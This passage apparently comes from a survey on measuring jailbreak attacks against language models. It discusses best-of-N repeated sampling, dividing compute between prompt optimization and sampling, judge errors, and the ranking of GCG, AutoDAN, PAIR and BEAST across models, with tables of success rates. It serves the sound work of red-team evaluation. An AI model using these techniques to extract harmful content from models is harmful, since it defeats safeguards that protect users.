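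They then sampled 49 replies per request at each of 49 settings. The average success rate of a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, where sampling is most random. The share of requests with at least one success still rose with temperature, because that share also depends on how success is spread over requests. For example, if two requests succeed 40% and 0% of the time, the average is 20%, and 49 tries break only the first. At 30% and 10%, the average is the same, but 49 tries almost certainly break both.

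Repeating the same request is therefore a strong baseline attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each of 160 unaltered requests, and Llama 2 7B gave at least one reply judged successful for 83% of them. In an earlier study with these requests, the best of 17 attacks reached 88% with about as many tries, and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, and many of the requests were fairly harmless, so the 83% is a poor measure of danger. But it does cast doubt on how much the more elaborate attacks added.

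Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, report a similar effect on 50 requests. In their main benchmark, Llama 2 complied with none of the unaltered requests. When they sampled 100 replies to each, a language-model judge counted half the requests as broken. A keyword rule counted all of them as broken, although some replies were incoherent or off topic.

Two attacks on the model Vicuna also swapped rank when their settings changed. One repeatedly rewrites the request, and the other wraps it in a fictional story. The rewriting attack led by 32 points when it was allowed up to 25 replies and the story attack was allowed one. It trailed by 50 points when each was allowed up to five. This change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

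### Predicting success at larger N

The ranking of two attacks can also depend on how many tries they get, even when both get the same number. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The attack with the lower success rate on the first attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

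To predict such curves, they assume that the success probabilities of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its parameter α is small when many requests have a probability close to zero. If ASR(n) is the success rate after n attempts, then for large n and N

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) · (n/N)^α

For example, suppose an attack has broken 60% of requests after 100 attempts. With α = 0.3, continuing to 1,000 attempts would break about half of the remaining 40%, raising the success rate to about 80%. With α = 0.1, the rate would reach only 68%. Feng and colleagues used results from 100 attempts to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

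The formula always approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows, so it can't represent requests that an attack will never break. It also extrapolates the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, it has a 39% chance of counting at least one of 50 harmless replies as a success.

### Dividing compute between optimizing and sampling

Since reading more replies can only raise the many-trial rate, a fair comparison has to charge the attacker for them. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, treat an attack as a division of a fixed compute budget B. If the attack takes T optimization steps and samples n_t replies after step t, then

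Σ_t (cost of step t + n_t · cost of one reply) ≤ B

The study ran five attacks on 100 HarmBench requests and saved every intermediate prompt. It then sampled replies to each prompt at temperature 0.7, which made it possible to calculate afterwards what any schedule of optimizing and sampling would have achieved. The StrongREJECT judge scored the replies, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success.

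The five attacks were GCG, GCG with the expected-score objective from Geisler and colleagues, PAIR, AutoDAN (which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm), and BEAST (which builds a suffix token by token). The second column of the table gives the compute for one optimization step as a multiple of that for one more 256-token reply. The other columns give success rates with one reply and with 50.

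| Attack | Cost of a step | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3, circuit breakers | Llama 2, "deeply aligned" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 92 | 25% → 73% | 32% → 65% | 3% → 12% | 6% → 37% |
| GCG, expected score | 392 | 37% → 84% | 37% → 68% | 4% → 13% | 12% → 54% |
| AutoDAN | 322 | 61% → 96% | 71% → 96% | 1% → 8% | 1% → 4% |
| BEAST | 45 | 9% → 27% | 21% → 52% | 1% → 3% | 0% → 4% |
| PAIR | 35 | 18% → 44% | 12% → 36% | 1% → 5% | 2% → 12% |

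Sampling 50 replies takes less compute than a single GCG step, but it roughly doubled GCG's success rate on Llama 3.1 and raised it sixfold on the deeply aligned model, which had extra training to return to a refusal after it starts to comply. To match the harm that the ordinary attacks achieved, the schedules that needed the least compute used 100 to 200 replies. For higher targets, the best number was close to 500, the most that Beyer and colleagues tried, so the optimum may be higher. Sampling reduced the compute needed for a given success rate by up to a factor of 100, and raised success by up to 37 points at equal compute. Results were similar whether the replies came at the end of the search, in its last few steps or evenly throughout.

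The best way to divide effort between optimizing the prompt and sampling replies depends on the model. On Llama 3.1, sampling 100 replies to the unaltered request succeeded on 44% of requests and took about as much compute as one GCG step, while a full GCG run with one reply succeeded on 32%. Sampling 1,000 replies to the unaltered request raised success to 61%, close to the 65% that GCG reached with 50 replies. On the deeply aligned model, however, 1,000 replies to the unaltered request succeeded on only 9% of requests, compared with 37% for GCG with 50 replies. An evaluator who only sampled replies, without optimizing the prompt, would badly overestimate that model's safety.

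### What the optimization steps contribute

When an attack checks a reply after every step, its success rate can rise with more steps even if the prompts don't improve. If each reply has a 3% chance of being harmful, 20 steps will produce at least one harmful reply 46% of the time. To separate the effect of better prompts from that of extra replies, Beyer and colleagues compared prompts from different steps using the same number of replies for each. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently improved on their starting prompts. AutoDAN's hand-written templates already worked so well on the two undefended models that they left little room for improvement.

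GCG mostly reduced how often the models refused. The share of non-refusals that were seriously harmful stayed almost constant, except on the deeply aligned model. The version with the expected-score objective showed the same pattern, which is surprising because that objective directly rewards harmful content. Beyer and colleagues reran this version with StrongREJECT as the guiding judge and got similar results, so a mismatch between judges doesn't explain the pattern.

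### When the safer model changes

Under GCG, Gemma 3 1B looks safer than Llama 3.1 with one reply, with attack success rates of 25% and 32%, but less safe with 50 replies, at 73% and 65%. Beyer and colleagues attribute the reversal to Gemma's tendency to produce rare but severe replies. With 100 requests, each gap is only about one standard error if the two models' results are treated as independent, so the reversal alone is weak evidence that the number of replies affects the comparison. The expected-score version of GCG gives better evidence, because its success rate was the same on both models with one reply but 16 points higher on Gemma with 50.

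The two defended models differ even more clearly when more replies are sampled. With one reply, GCG broke 3% and 6% of requests, which suggests defences of similar strength. With 50, it broke 12% of requests on the circuit-breaker model and 37% on the deeply aligned one.

Some of these successes are false positives from the judge. Two people checked 400 replies that the judge had labelled harmful. The label was correct for 59% of those from single-reply runs and 54% of those from sampled runs in which only one reply had been labelled harmful. Correcting for such errors lowered GCG's success rate on Llama 3.1 from 32% to 25% with one reply and from 65% to 62% with 50.

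This correction is questionable. Beyer and colleagues say they multiplied the single-reply rate by the judge's precision, but 59% of 32% is 19%, not 25%. The small correction at 50 replies also seems to assume that the judge's errors on the same request are independent. If the judge misclassifies one reply to a request, it may well misclassify similar replies too, and the true rate would then be lower than 62%.

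### Reply length and other settings

The evaluator also chooses where to cut off each reply. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found that changing the number of generated tokens could move the measured success rate by up to 30% under the refusal-phrase rule described earlier, whose verdict depends on how much of the reply it checks. *HarmBench* therefore fixes the length at 512 tokens and uses a trained classifier as its judge.

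In their position paper, Beyer and colleagues note that the field still has no common standard and recommend judging the whole reply, as a real user would see it. Reply length also matters when comparing attacks at equal compute, because doubling it roughly halves the number of replies that can be generated.

The position paper shows that apparently minor choices can substantially change an attack's measured success rate. GCG's many-trial success rate on Llama 3.1 ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on the prompt template, the model's numerical precision and the filter for token sequences that a user couldn't type. Without the recommended system prompt, it fell to 47%. These figures come from 100 requests, so sampling error accounts for some of the smaller differences. Even with 150 requests, a measured rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval from about 42% to 58%.

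Papers also tend to report each attack at a single budget. By default, GCG tests 512 candidates in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 forward passes per request. It often succeeds much earlier, so a comparison at the default settings overstates the compute it needs. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at either equal budgets or equal success rates.

### Many short searches or one long one

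An evaluator can also split the optimization budget across several searches. Unlike PGD, GCG doesn't need a new starting point for each search to get different results, because it samples its candidate swaps at random.

Xiao and colleagues use this in the broader search mentioned earlier. They replace one run of 500 updates with ten runs of 30, then continue the four most promising suffixes for 50 updates each, which keeps the total at 500. On Llama 2, about a third of their gain over GCG came from the broader search, and the rest came from the rule for picking the final suffix.

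The selection rule matters so much because the attack submits only one suffix. When an attack on an image classifier is restarted, one successful run is enough, and the evaluator can check each run directly. In the suffix attack, a better suffix among the 14 end points helps only if the attack selects it based on its loss. With the total fixed at 500 updates, Xiao and colleagues found that success on other models generally improved with more than one initial run but often peaked at around ten, because more runs left too few updates for the promising suffixes.

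The paper reports that search time fell from 471 to 195 minutes and attributes the drop to the staged search. But the number of updates was the same, so either each update must have taken less time or some of the runs must have overlapped. The success rates are better evidence for a comparison at equal numbers of updates than the times are for a claim about speed.

GCG's success also depends on its initial suffix. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports that a strong initial suffix gave GCG a head start, and *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) found that better initialization alone can substantially raise its success. The initial suffix matters more against models with extra safety training. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), where the forbidden output is the word "purple", GCG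 needed longer suffixes, more steps and sometimes a handmade initial suffix against such models. An evaluation that keeps the default initial suffix and step count may therefore overstate robustness most for the models that look safest.

In *Claudini* (2026), automated research agents compared more than 30 existing methods at a fixed compute budget and developed new ones that outperformed them all.

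### Counting each request once

The worst-case rule for classifiers carries over if the evaluator counts a request as broken when any attack produces a harmful reply to it. For n requests,

worst-case success rate = (1/n) · Σ_i max over attacks a and replies k of J_i(a, k)

where J_i(a, k) is 1 if the judge marks reply k under attack a as harmful, and 0 otherwise.

The average success rate over a set of attacks can be much lower than the rate of the strongest attack. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks on ten models with the same judge. The average success rate on GPT-3.5-Turbo was 78.8%, but several attacks reached 100%. On newer models, success was extremely uneven across attacks, and a few could work very well even when the average was low. Mazeika and colleagues found that every model they tested was weak against at least one attack, and that every attack did badly on at least one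 model.

The share of requests broken can be much higher than the success rate per attempt. Suppose an evaluator makes ten attempts on each of 100 requests and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 5%, but the share of requests broken could be anywhere from 5%, if every attempt on five requests succeeded, to 50%, if each success was on a different request.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports the share of attack attempts that succeeded. Across the two kinds of attack that all three of its models faced, the rates were 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. These rates don't measure how many requests a persistent attacker could eventually succeed on, and the models could rank differently by that measure. The strongest attack differed between models.

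With worst-case counting, every added attack brings more replies and more chances for the judge to make a mistake. Thirty attacks with one reply each should therefore at least have a higher success rate than 30 replies to the unaltered request. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) recommends running each attack prompt several times and recording how often it succeeds. If evaluators publish those counts for every request and attack, readers can calculate the single-reply rate and estimate the worst-case rate for different numbers of replies.
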